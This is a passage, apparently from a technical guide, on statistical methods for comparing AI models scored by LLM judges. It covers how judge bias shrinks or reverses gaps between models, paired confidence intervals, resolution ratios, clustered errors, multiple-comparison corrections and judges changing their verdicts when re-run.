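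## The case that judge bias matters more than random error

If a judge favours one model's answers, adding prompts only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. Some researchers therefore see bias as a more serious problem than random error.

### How a judge's errors change a gap

Suppose a judge marks each answer as a pass or a fail. Let t be the share of a model's answers that are truly good, q1 the share of good answers that the judge passes (its sensitivity), and q0 the share of bad answers that it fails (its specificity). The judge also passes some bad answers by mistake, so the pass rate it reports is

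t × q1 + (1 − t) × (1 − q0).

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, rewrites this as t × J + (1 − q0), where J is Youden's J, equal to q1 + q0 − 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. If q1 and q0 are the same for two models, the term 1 − q0 cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the judged gap is J times the true gap.

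For example, a judge with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.7 has a J of 0.6. If two models truly pass 70% and 65% of the time, the judge passes them 72% and 69% of the time, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. The order is still right, but detecting the smaller gap takes almost three times as many prompts. Likewise, the earlier judge that picks the better answer 70% of the time has a J of 0.4, which is why a lead of 10 points shrank to 4.

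The result is worse if the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose both models truly pass 70% of the time and q1 is 0.9 for both. The judge catches 70% of the first model's bad answers but only 60% of the second's, perhaps because the second model's mistakes are better written. The judge would then report pass rates of 72% for the first model and 75% for the second, a 3-point gap between equally good models.

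Whether this 3-point bias outweighs random error depends on the number of prompts. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 7 points on 80 prompts, so random error easily hides the bias. At about 430 prompts, the standard error equals the bias. On 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.6 points, and a typical 95% interval would run from 1.8 to 4.2 points in favour of a model that is no better.

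### Judged gaps with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested for this effect using questions with known answers. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without seeing its final choice and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table gives Gemma 3's score minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

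| Subject | True gap | Gap according to Mistral Large | Gap according to Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

In six of the eight comparisons, the 95% interval around the judged gap did not contain the true gap. In biology, both judges scored Qwen more than 11 points above Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 was the better model. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct solutions but 75% of Gemma 3's. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had almost the same rates, so a preference for its own model family cannot explain the difference.

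The two accurate results were lucky. In law, Mistral Large gave the two models pass rates of 72.3% and 69.8%, when the true rates were 33.4% and 30.8%. The measured gap of 2.5 points was close to the true gap of 2.6, but the judge's J was below 0.2 for both models. If a judge that weak had treated both models alike, it would have shrunk the gap to about 0.4 points.

These results show that a judge can reverse a comparison with apparent confidence, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens. Fiedler tested only one pair of models, and the judges were often poor, with J between 0.09 and 0.67. Some of their errors may also have been reasonable. The answer key credited any correct choice, but the judges had instructions to fail reasoning that was not sufficient to reach the answer, so they could fail a correct choice that was badly explained.

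### What agreement and consistency can show

Benchmark builders usually defend a judge by citing its agreement with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested this defence on 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with human labels 84.9% of the time, but its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51.

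Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. If there are three possible verdicts and the chance agreement is a third, an observed agreement of 67% gives a kappa of (0.67 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.5.

Chance agreement explains less than half of the drop from 84.9% agreement to a kappa of 0.51, although Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to it. Even if chance agreement were 50%, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, because the percentage leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. With ties included, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement, which is roughly how often the human voters in the original MT-Bench study agreed with each other.

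The low kappa is weak evidence against the judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that many answers allow more than one reasonable rating, so a single human label is an imperfect standard.

JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness, separates judges much better, with kappa ranging from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6. Kappa equals J when both outcomes are equally common and the judge is equally accurate on each. By that rough conversion, GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.31, would preserve less than a third of a true gap between two models on such questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 would preserve most of it.

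But kappa doesn't show which model benefits from the errors. Two judges can have the same kappa even though one makes mistakes in both directions and the other makes them mostly in favour of one model, and only the second would create a false gap between the models.

Repeating the test doesn't reveal such a preference either, because the judge has the same preference in every run. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.992, yet its share of verdicts for the first answer was 19 percentage points from 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less consistent, at 0.958, but its share was only 0.4 points from 50%.

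Other statistics that need no correct labels have the same weakness. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote short science answers, recorded which of ten required points each one contained, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the answers against the list. A standard measure of internal consistency, which reflects how strongly the ten marks vary together across answers, was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for the correct ones. The judge's errors barely changed this measure, although nearly all of them gave credit for missing points. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

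*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of LLM judges, finds that researchers have extensively tested whether judges repeat their verdicts but have paid little attention to whether the verdicts measure the intended quality.

### Whether leniency cancels in a comparison

A lenient judge doesn't necessarily favour either model. With Claude Haiku 4.5's error rates, an answer containing 8 of the 10 points would score about 8.2 on average, and an answer containing 4 would score about 4.6. The weaker answer gains more because it has more missing points that the judge can wrongly credit. This shrinks the gap by about a tenth, but the better answer still scores higher on average.

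Leniency depends on how researchers set up the judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten judges rate the toxicity of 521 sentences on four different scales. After conversion to a common scale of 1 to 7, changing the scale alone moved a judge's average rating by up to 0.93 points. Most of this shift came from a scale running from −3 to 3, which produced higher toxicity ratings, probably because judges treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint. Without that scale, the largest shift was 0.29 points.

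In a second task, the same judges marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 difficult questions with the correct answers in front of them, and were right 96.5% of the time. Longer instructions made them stricter, and the paper's abstract reports a "leniency drop of 28.9 percentage points". Leniency here means the share of a judge's errors that are false passes. Because the judges made few errors, the longer instructions lowered the reported pass rate by only about 2 points, based on the paper's error counts.

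Changing the judge had a larger effect. The same counts imply that Gemini 3.7 Flash overstated the pass rate by 5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Terra understated it by 0.8 points, a difference of 6.4 points on identical answers. Small gaps between scores from different judges are therefore not meaningful comparisons. These figures are approximate, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff set most of the correct labels by a majority vote of the judges themselves.

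Worked examples in a judge's instructions can also change how lenient it is. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that, in tests on questions about videos, a judge passed more answers when most of its examples showed answers being accepted, but did not become correspondingly stricter when most showed answers being rejected.

Neither study compares two models under the same change of instructions, so neither can show whether the shifts cancel. Yorke made that comparison with the Arena-Hard answers described earlier, keeping GPT-4.1 as the judge and varying its instructions. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the outcome on 26.9% of prompts but moved the overall score by only −0.5 points (95% interval −1.9 to +1.0). Describing the task as coding assistance moved the score by +0.5 points. In both cases the effects on the two models largely cancelled.

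The effects of a third change did not cancel out. When GPT-4.1 judged without reasoning first, under instructions that also left out several other steps, the score fell by 4.1 points, from 53.5 to 49.4, and ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts. More ties pull a score towards 50, which could explain up to 3.5 of the 4.1 points. Most of the fall may therefore come from the loss of a small lead, with little or no new preference for the other model.

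Both models in Yorke's test, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, came from OpenAI, and their similarity may have helped the shifts cancel. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, two judge set-ups that differed only in the judge model disagreed on 4.1% of all answers, but on 36.5% of the 47 most ambiguous ones. This suggests that a stricter judge would lower the score of a model that gives many borderline answers more than that of a model whose answers are clearly right or wrong, so the shifts would not cancel. Two versions of the same model probably give similar numbers of borderline answers, so comparing them should be safer than comparing models from different developers.

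### Judges that depart from their criteria

A judge can also treat two models alike and still measure something other than what its instructions describe. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem on Arena-Hard by measuring how much of a judge's overall verdict follows from its marks on the separate criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), which uses the same measure, describes the method as a regression that predicts the overall verdict from the criterion marks, including combinations of them. The variation the regression cannot predict comes from some other source.

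For one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, more than 90% of the variation was unexplained. Across popular judges, the marks on most criteria also correlated with one another at above 0.93. These marks may all reflect one general impression of each answer. If so, a polished answer could also earn a higher mark for correctness, and a benchmark meant to measure several qualities would in effect measure one.

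These results may have explanations other than judge bias. Good answers are often good in several ways, which would raise the correlations. The unexplained variation may be partly re-run noise, which averages out, or it may come from the judge weighing sensible considerations that the criteria omit. This variation would create a false gap between two models only if it favoured one model's answers, and neither measure tests for that.

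Feuer and colleagues also compare judges by Cronbach's alpha, another measure of internal consistency. Zhu accepts that using the same benchmark for every judge makes this comparison fairer, but notes that alpha can rise when a judge's errors cluster. The judge with the highest alpha may therefore not be the most accurate.

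## How to put a confidence interval on the difference between two models

Researchers can calculate how large a gap chance alone could produce, whatever the judge's biases. They need the standard error of the difference between the two models' scores, which the error bars on the separate scores do not provide.

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 prompts. A judge compares each answer with a fixed baseline's answer and picks a winner, with no ties. A wins on 62% of the prompts and B on 59%, a gap of 3 percentage points.

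### Why overlapping error bars are the wrong test

Each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 95% intervals run from 57.7% to 66.3% for A and from 54.7% to 63.3% for B. The gap between the two models is not significant, but the overlap between these intervals doesn't prove that.

As with neighbouring models on Arena-Hard, requiring that the error bars not overlap is a stricter test than significance. Here the gap would have to reach 8.6 points, the sum of the two half-widths, but chance would rarely push A's score up and B's score down by a full half-width at the same time. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points and the 95% interval for the gap is 3 ± 6.1 points. A gap of 7 points would therefore be significant even though the error bars still overlapped. Arawjo lists reading overlapping error bars by eye among the common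 practices that fail to show whether the best-scoring system is really the best.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

The errors in the two models' scores are correlated, because both models answered the same prompts and were compared with the same baseline answers. If the baseline's answer to a prompt is poor, both models will probably beat it. A sample with many such prompts raises both scores and has little effect on the difference between them.

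To use this, give each model a 1 for a win and a 0 for a loss, and subtract B's result from A's on every prompt. The average of these paired differences is the gap. Their variance is the average of (a − b)², where a and b are the two models' deviations from their own averages. Expanding the square into a² + b² − 2ab gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to win on the same prompts. It equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance in the example is 0.236 + 0.242 − 2 × 0.119, or about 0.239. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The interval narrows from ±6.1 to ±4.3 points and now runs from −1.3 to +7.3, so the gap is still not significant.

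A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to roughly these counts:

| | B wins | B loses |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 243 | 67 |
| A loses | 52 | 138 |

The models have the same result on 381 prompts, so the difference on each is zero. All the evidence about which model is better comes from the other 119, which split 67 to 52.

The correlation makes a large difference to what the same two scores can show:

| Correlation between the models' results | 95% interval for the gap | Prompts needed to detect 3 points |
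|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 ± 6.1 | about 4,160 |
| 0.5 | 3 ± 4.3 | about 2,080 |
| 0.8 | 3 ± 2.7 | about 830 |
| 0.9 | 3 ± 1.9 | about 420 |

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, with the highest between versions of the same model. Correlations may be lower on judged benchmarks, because a judge's re-run noise affects each model's scores separately.

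Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no new data. He asks developers to publish the correlation alongside the two standard errors so that readers can calculate the paired standard error themselves. He shows why this matters with two invented models, Dreadnought and Galleon. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on one test and 2.7 on a second, and trails by 2.5 on a third, but only its loss on the third test, which has 5,000 questions, is statistically significant.

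### How many prompts a gap needs

A test has 80% power when the true gap is 2.80 standard errors of the difference. Solving for the number of prompts gives

N* = 7.85 × Var(A − B) / gap²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For a 3-point gap and a variance of 0.239, N* is about 2,080. Kotawala calls the number of prompts used divided by N* the resolution ratio. In the example it is 500/2,080, or about 0.24, so the benchmark has about a quarter of the prompts it would need.

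The resolution ratio contains the same information as a significance test, since it is the gap measured in standard errors, squared, then divided by 7.85. A gap that just reaches the 5% level has a ratio of 0.49, and requiring a ratio of 1 means requiring a p-value of about 0.005. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions, Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two small open models. The gap was significant by one standard test (p = 0.049) but not by another (p = 0.054), and its ratio was about 0.5.

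A low ratio does not show that two models are equal, and the ratio is as uncertain as the gap itself. In the example, a true gap of 7.3 points, the upper end of the interval, would need only about 350 prompts, but the number needed grows without limit as the true gap approaches zero. Anyone designing a benchmark should therefore use the smallest gap that would matter in practice in the formula, not a gap already observed.

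Common calculators can lead users to an N* half as large as it should be. Many of them assume two separate groups and report the number needed in each, and users with paired data may then multiply that number by 1 minus the correlation. In Kotawala's test case, comparing 65% with 60% at a correlation of 0.3 takes 1,028 prompts. Cohen's textbook formula, the program G\*Power and the R package pwr all return 736 per group, and multiplying by 0.7 gives only 515. This method adjusts the variance of one model's results, but the difference contains the variance of both. In the 62% against 59% example, it would give about 1,040 prompts, and a test of that size would detect a true 3-point gap only about half the time. Kotawala doesn't establish how often published studies make this mistake.

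He also describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired, but the formula in Miller's paper is paired.

### What several answers per prompt buy

Miller's sample-size formula separates the two sources of variance described earlier, the choice of prompts and the sampling of answers. In a comparison, the choice of prompts matters only because the gap between A and B varies from prompt to prompt. Averaging K answers per prompt divides the variance from sampling answers by K.

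In a worked example, he calculates how many questions a test needs to detect a 3-point gap if the choice of questions is the only source of noise. He assumes that each model's expected score is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and that the two models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.5. He gets 969 questions and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. However, the covariance he gives, 1/24, implies a paired variance of 1/12, and he mistakenly uses 1/9. The correct number of questions is about 727.

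But the running example leaves out the randomness of the answers, which a judged benchmark can't avoid. If each model gives one random answer per question, and each answer is either right or wrong, the same assumptions require about 3,630 questions instead of 2,080. The number rises because the randomness lowers the correlation between the two models, from 0.5 for their expected scores to about 0.17 for their actual results.

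How much averaging helps in practice depends on which part is larger. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both parts for many pairs of models and found that the random choice of answers usually contributes more to the error of a paired difference than the choice of questions. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, he estimates the smallest significant difference between two typical models that solve about half of them:

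| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

The two methods work best together because they reduce different errors. Pairing cancels the effect of question difficulty that the models share, and averaging reduces the random variation in individual answers.

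On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the error from variation between answers to the same question was about twice the error from the choice of questions, so it made up about four-fifths of the variance. If the same split applied to the running example, averaging five answers per prompt would narrow the interval from ±4.3 to about ±2.6 points. A gap that stayed at 3 points would then be significant. Raising the resolution ratio to 1 would take about 20 answers per prompt, or 10,000 from each model, compared with 2,080 if each answer were to a different prompt. Using new prompts therefore takes far fewer answers, but someone has to write them.

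All of Wang's data come from tests whose answers are right or wrong, so the split may differ on judged benchmarks. There, each extra answer also needs its own verdict, which adds to the cost but also averages out re-run noise, though it doesn't reduce the effect of the judge's preferences.

Lowering a model's temperature is not a substitute for averaging over several answers to each question. Miller shows that it can turn random variation between answers to the same question into fixed variation between questions, which more answers can't reduce. Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, are consistent with this. Most of the noise came from variation between answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from variation between questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

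Averaging over enough answers will also make a trivial difference statistically significant, even if model B has a 61% chance of success on every question and model A has 60%. Wang therefore advises setting a separate standard for how large a gap must be to matter.

### Why one error bar per model is not enough

Leaderboards usually print one interval for each model. When a benchmark uses a fixed baseline, that interval describes the model's results against the baseline, and Wang objects that it can't describe the gap between two other models. If two models are nearly identical but differ greatly from the baseline, their results against it vary widely from prompt to prompt, but they vary together, so the interval for the gap is much narrower than either model's own interval. In the running example, the separate intervals are about ±4.3 points however correlated the two models' results are,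 while the interval for the gap can be anywhere from ±6.1 to ±1.9, depending on that correlation.

Wang's own measurements make the objection less serious in practice. Across many pairs of models with similar scores, the variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's results. The standard error of a gap is then about the same as that of one score, as it would be if the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5. As a rough rule for readers who have only the published scores, a gap larger than the half-width of one model's 95% interval is probably significant.

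The rule assumes one answer per prompt, and Wang tested it only on benchmarks with answer keys. It is far too strict for near-identical versions of one model, such as the MMLU-Pro pairs with correlations above 0.9. Papers on training methods often compare such models, so per-prompt results are especially useful in those papers.

### Prompts that come in groups

The formulas so far treat prompts as independent. Prompts about the same document or topic often favour the same model, so ten such prompts provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds up the products of the deviations for every pair of prompts in the same group. This made the standard error of a score three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test.

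For groups of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation within groups. Arena-Hard draws two prompts from each topic. If the paired differences within a topic had a correlation of 0.2, the variance would rise by 20% and the interval in the example would widen from ±4.3 to ±4.7 points. The increase is greater for larger groups, so the correction matters most for benchmarks that set many tasks in the same project.

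Verdicts can form groups too. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals from four models in 200 subject contexts, with six pairwise comparisons in each. Resampling whole contexts instead of single comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, although the ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. Arena-Hard's two verdicts on each pair of answers also need to be resampled together, as do MT-Bench's two turns.

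Clustered methods work badly when there are few clusters. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark built on templates. When each problem came from a different template, scores varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When all 100 came from ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this coverage to 85%. For 40 coding tasks from only two software projects, resampling whole projects gave just 53% coverage, because two projects are too few to estimate how much projects differ. Qiu instead estimated the correlation within clusters from earlier results, which raised coverage to 93–98% for average scores.

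### What large leaderboards can resolve

Kotawala applied the resolution ratio to two public leaderboards. On the older one, he compared each pair of five small open models on four tasks, which gave 40 comparisons. The ratio was below 1 in 11 of them, including all seven with a gap of up to 2 points. It was at least 1 for every gap above 5 points.

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, 24 times as many as Arena-Hard has prompts. Even so, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in its top ten, all smaller than 0.9 points, were unresolved. A gap also takes fewer questions to resolve when the two models' scores are more strongly correlated. Resolving a 1.2-point gap between two versions of the same model, with a correlation of 0.92, took about 1,700 questions, while a larger gap of 1.9 points between two less similar models, with a correlation of 0.45, took about 5,800.

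When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as groups, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 4 to 6. The number of questions required for one 6.6-point gap rose from 433 to 13,621. That lead came mainly from particular subjects, so it might not hold in others.

Whether 4 or 6 gaps count as unresolved depends on the claim. Grouping by subject makes sense if the 14 subjects are treated as a sample from a larger set. If the claim concerns only these 14, in their present proportions, the differences between subjects are not sampling error. Qiu illustrates this with MATH-500, where scores varied almost three times as much when the mix of topics and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, but ordinary intervals were wide enough when the mix stayed fixed. The count also depends on how the groups are defined. Kotawala found between 5 and 9 unresolved gaps with other meaningful groupings.

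Both leaderboards score answers against a key. A judged benchmark usually has far fewer prompts, and re-run noise and the judge's mistakes add further error. For similar models, a judged benchmark of ordinary size would therefore leave a larger share of gaps unresolved than the 4 out of 9 found here.

### Choosing a method

With several hundred unrelated prompts, the normal approximation is enough, and the interval is the average paired difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Researchers should calculate the variance from the differences themselves. Miller notes that the formula p(1 − p) tends to make intervals too wide unless the results are all plain wins and losses.

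On small benchmarks the approximation gives intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions for which they knew the true score. At 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval for one model contained the true score 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. They found the same weakness in paired and clustered comparisons, and recommend the Wilson interval for a single score and Bayesian methods for comparisons.

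For paired wins and losses, Arawjo found that the simpler Bonett-Price interval is more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues propose. The Bonett-Price method adds one imaginary prompt to the count of prompts that only the first model wins and one to the count that only the second wins. In the running example, this leaves the interval at ±4.3 points. If two models had identical results on all 20 prompts of a test, the ordinary interval would have zero width, while the Bonett-Price interval would be about ±12.6 points. At 100 prompts the choice of interval matters less, because coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is a smaller error than ignoring the pairing.

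#### Bootstrapping

The bootstrap, which Arena-Hard used for single scores, also works for paired differences. It resamples whole prompts, keeps both models' results for each one, and recalculates the gap each time. Drawing prompts separately for each model would lose the pairing and widen the interval back to ±6.1.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but it is useful for scores without a simple formula, such as win rates from a Bradley-Terry model. It does not solve the problem of small samples, and Arawjo advises against using it with fewer than 100 prompts.

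When there are several answers per prompt, the analyst also has to choose what to resample. The job-search company Indeed simulated the options for a 2026 post on its engineering blog. The simulated model had a true accuracy of 70% and labelled each of 200 inputs five times.

| What the program resamples | Intervals containing the true accuracy | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, each with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
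| Inputs, then runs within each input | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Inputs, with one run picked at random | 100% | 12.7 points |
| Inputs, with the most common label of the five | 0% | 8.9 points |

Resampling inputs, with all of each input's runs kept together, is the best choice. The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the runs within each input, which counts the variation between runs roughly twice. Using the most common label across runs fails because it measures the accuracy of a majority vote instead of a single run. If a model chooses between two labels and is right 70% of the time, the majority of three runs is right about 78% of the time.

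Nearly all the variation in Indeed's simulation came from the runs, which exaggerates the differences between methods. Ayyagari also used a hierarchical bootstrap to count the neighbouring pairs that could not be told apart. His intervals are probably only slightly too wide, because his repeats varied only the judge's verdicts, and few verdicts changed between repeats.

#### Ties

If the judge can declare a tie with the baseline, a tie usually counts as half a win. The method stays the same because the variance of the paired differences already accounts for these half wins.

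Ties need more care when the judge compares A and B directly. Suppose A wins 67 comparisons, B wins 52 and 381 are ties. A's lead is 3 points if ties count and almost 13 points (56% to 44%) if they are excluded. Neither lead is statistically significant, because the usual test statistic is (67 − 52)/√(67 + 52) in both cases, or about 1.4, which is below the required 1.96. A paper that reports only the lead without ties should also report the number of ties.

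The software library *evalci* (2026) switches from this approximation to exact binomial probabilities when there are fewer than 25 decisive results. For graded scores, it offers a permutation test, which randomly reverses the sign of each paired difference to see how often chance produces a gap at least as large as the one observed.

### Correcting for many comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive in about one in 20 comparisons between equally good models. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if they were all equally good, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ.

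The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. If A and B were neighbours in a table of ten models and all nine gaps between neighbours were tested, the interval for their difference would widen from ±4.3 to ±6.1 points, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about 3,470 prompts instead of 2,080. Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient, because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results instead of the chance of having any.

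Comparisons on a shared set of prompts are correlated, so the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. For p-values, Arawjo recommends the Shaffer method or, with at least 30 prompts, the Romano-Wolf method. For a set of intervals, he recommends the Šidák method, which differs little from Bonferroni.

In Kotawala's data, the correction raised the number of unresolved comparisons from 11 to 14 out of 40 on the older leaderboard and left it at 4 out of 9 on MMLU-Pro. It changed the result only for gaps that were already close to the limit.

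A single comparison chosen in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who tests ten versions of a method and reports the best one does need to correct, even if only one comparison appears in the table. Adding prompts until a result becomes significant also makes false positives more likely. Some methods remain valid whenever the researcher stops, but on MMLU-Pro they roughly doubled the number of questions Kotawala needed.

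### A step-by-step procedure

1. Before running the test, choose the comparison and the smallest gap that would matter. Estimate the variance of the paired difference from earlier results with similar models, or use p(1 − p) if there are none. For win rates near 60%, detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 750 prompts.
2. Give both models the same prompts, judge, instructions and baseline answers. Save every verdict with its prompt.
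3. Combine all verdicts on the same prompt, such as those for both answer orders, both turns and any repeated answers, into one average per model.
4. Subtract one model's result from the other's on each prompt. Calculate the average difference and its standard error.
5. With several hundred prompts, use the normal approximation or the paired bootstrap. With 100 or fewer, use the Bonett-Price interval for wins and losses. For continuous scores Arawjo recommends a t-interval on a logit scale.
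6. If prompts come in groups, use clustered standard errors or resample whole groups. With fewer than about ten groups, estimate the correlation within groups from earlier results.
7. Correct for the number of comparisons made, including any left out of the final table.
8. Report the gap, its interval, the number of prompts, the correlation between the models and the resolution ratio, and publish the per-prompt results. In the running example, this would read: 3.0 points, 95% interval −1.3 to +7.3, 500 prompts, correlation 0.5, resolution ratio 0.24.
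9. State that the interval applies to the judge used. A claim about other judges needs Anand's additional term for the model-by-judge interaction, and a claim about human preferences needs human labels.

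## Whether more prompts or more judges make a comparison sharper

In the running example, the 95% interval for the gap between models A and B on 500 prompts is 3 ± 4.3 points. Two studies from 2026 give opposite advice on how to narrow such an interval. According to Ayyagari, benchmarks have too few prompts to separate neighbouring models, and noise in the judge's verdicts adds almost nothing to the uncertainty. Anand recommends adding judges before adding prompts, because beyond a modest number each extra prompt helps very little.

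The two studies measured different kinds of judge error. Ayyagari repeated the same test with the same judge, whereas Anand estimated how much the gap between two models would change if a different judge scored them.

### How often a judge changes its verdict

Ayyagari ran each judge ten times at temperature zero on the same saved answers from ten models. His flip rate is the probability that two of these runs give different verdicts on the same comparison, counting a change from a win to a tie as a flip. On MT-Bench, the judge grades each answer on its own, so a flip is a change in which of two models has the higher grade, or in whether they are tied.

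| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% |

Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, so all the flips came from the other 12.5%. On those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, not far from the 50% that coin tosses would give.

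Haiku's consistency may be partly due to caching, because Ayyagari did not prevent the serving platform from returning stored verdicts. Haiku's flip rate was above zero, so not every repeat was a copy, but some may have been, and he therefore treats all his rates as lower bounds. Almost all of Anand's first batch of repeats were copies, which he noticed only because he had logged an identifier for each response. Without such a check, a flip rate near zero is weak evidence that a judge is consistent.

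*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports higher rates. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict. At a temperature of 0, this fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

These rates are not directly comparable with Ayyagari's. Yagubyan counts verdicts that depart from the majority, while Ayyagari counts pairs of runs that disagree. Yagubyan's 13.6% would be between 14% and 24% by Ayyagari's measure. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between repeats, so part of the variation is position bias, and he chose answers of similar quality, which are the hardest to judge consistently. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gives a range of 2% to 9% for frontier judges under simple repetition, which is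 closer to Ayyagari's figures.

Yagubyan found that it takes 11 repeats for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of all 50. Those repeats help when the verdict on a single prompt must be right, but a benchmark only has to get the average over many prompts right. He calculates that about 14 outcomes on a 100-question benchmark would differ from the majority verdict, and warns that this could reverse gaps of up to 10 points. But many of those differences cancel out in the average. A win rate near 50% on 100 prompts has a standard error of 5 points, and removing all re-run noise of this size would still leave at least 3.6 points.

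### What a perfectly consistent judge would resolve

Ayyagari used the bootstrap to separate re-run noise from the effect of the choice of prompts. He ranked the ten models under each judge and tested the nine adjacent pairs in three ways. To imitate a perfectly consistent judge, he averaged the ten runs on each prompt and resampled only the prompts. To isolate re-run noise, he kept the prompts fixed and drew one of the ten runs at random for each. Finally, he resampled the prompts and drew one run at random for each, as in an ordinary benchmark that judges each prompt once. He counted a pair as unresolved if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the resamples.

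| Benchmark and judge | Unresolved pairs of 9, prompts vary | Re-runs vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

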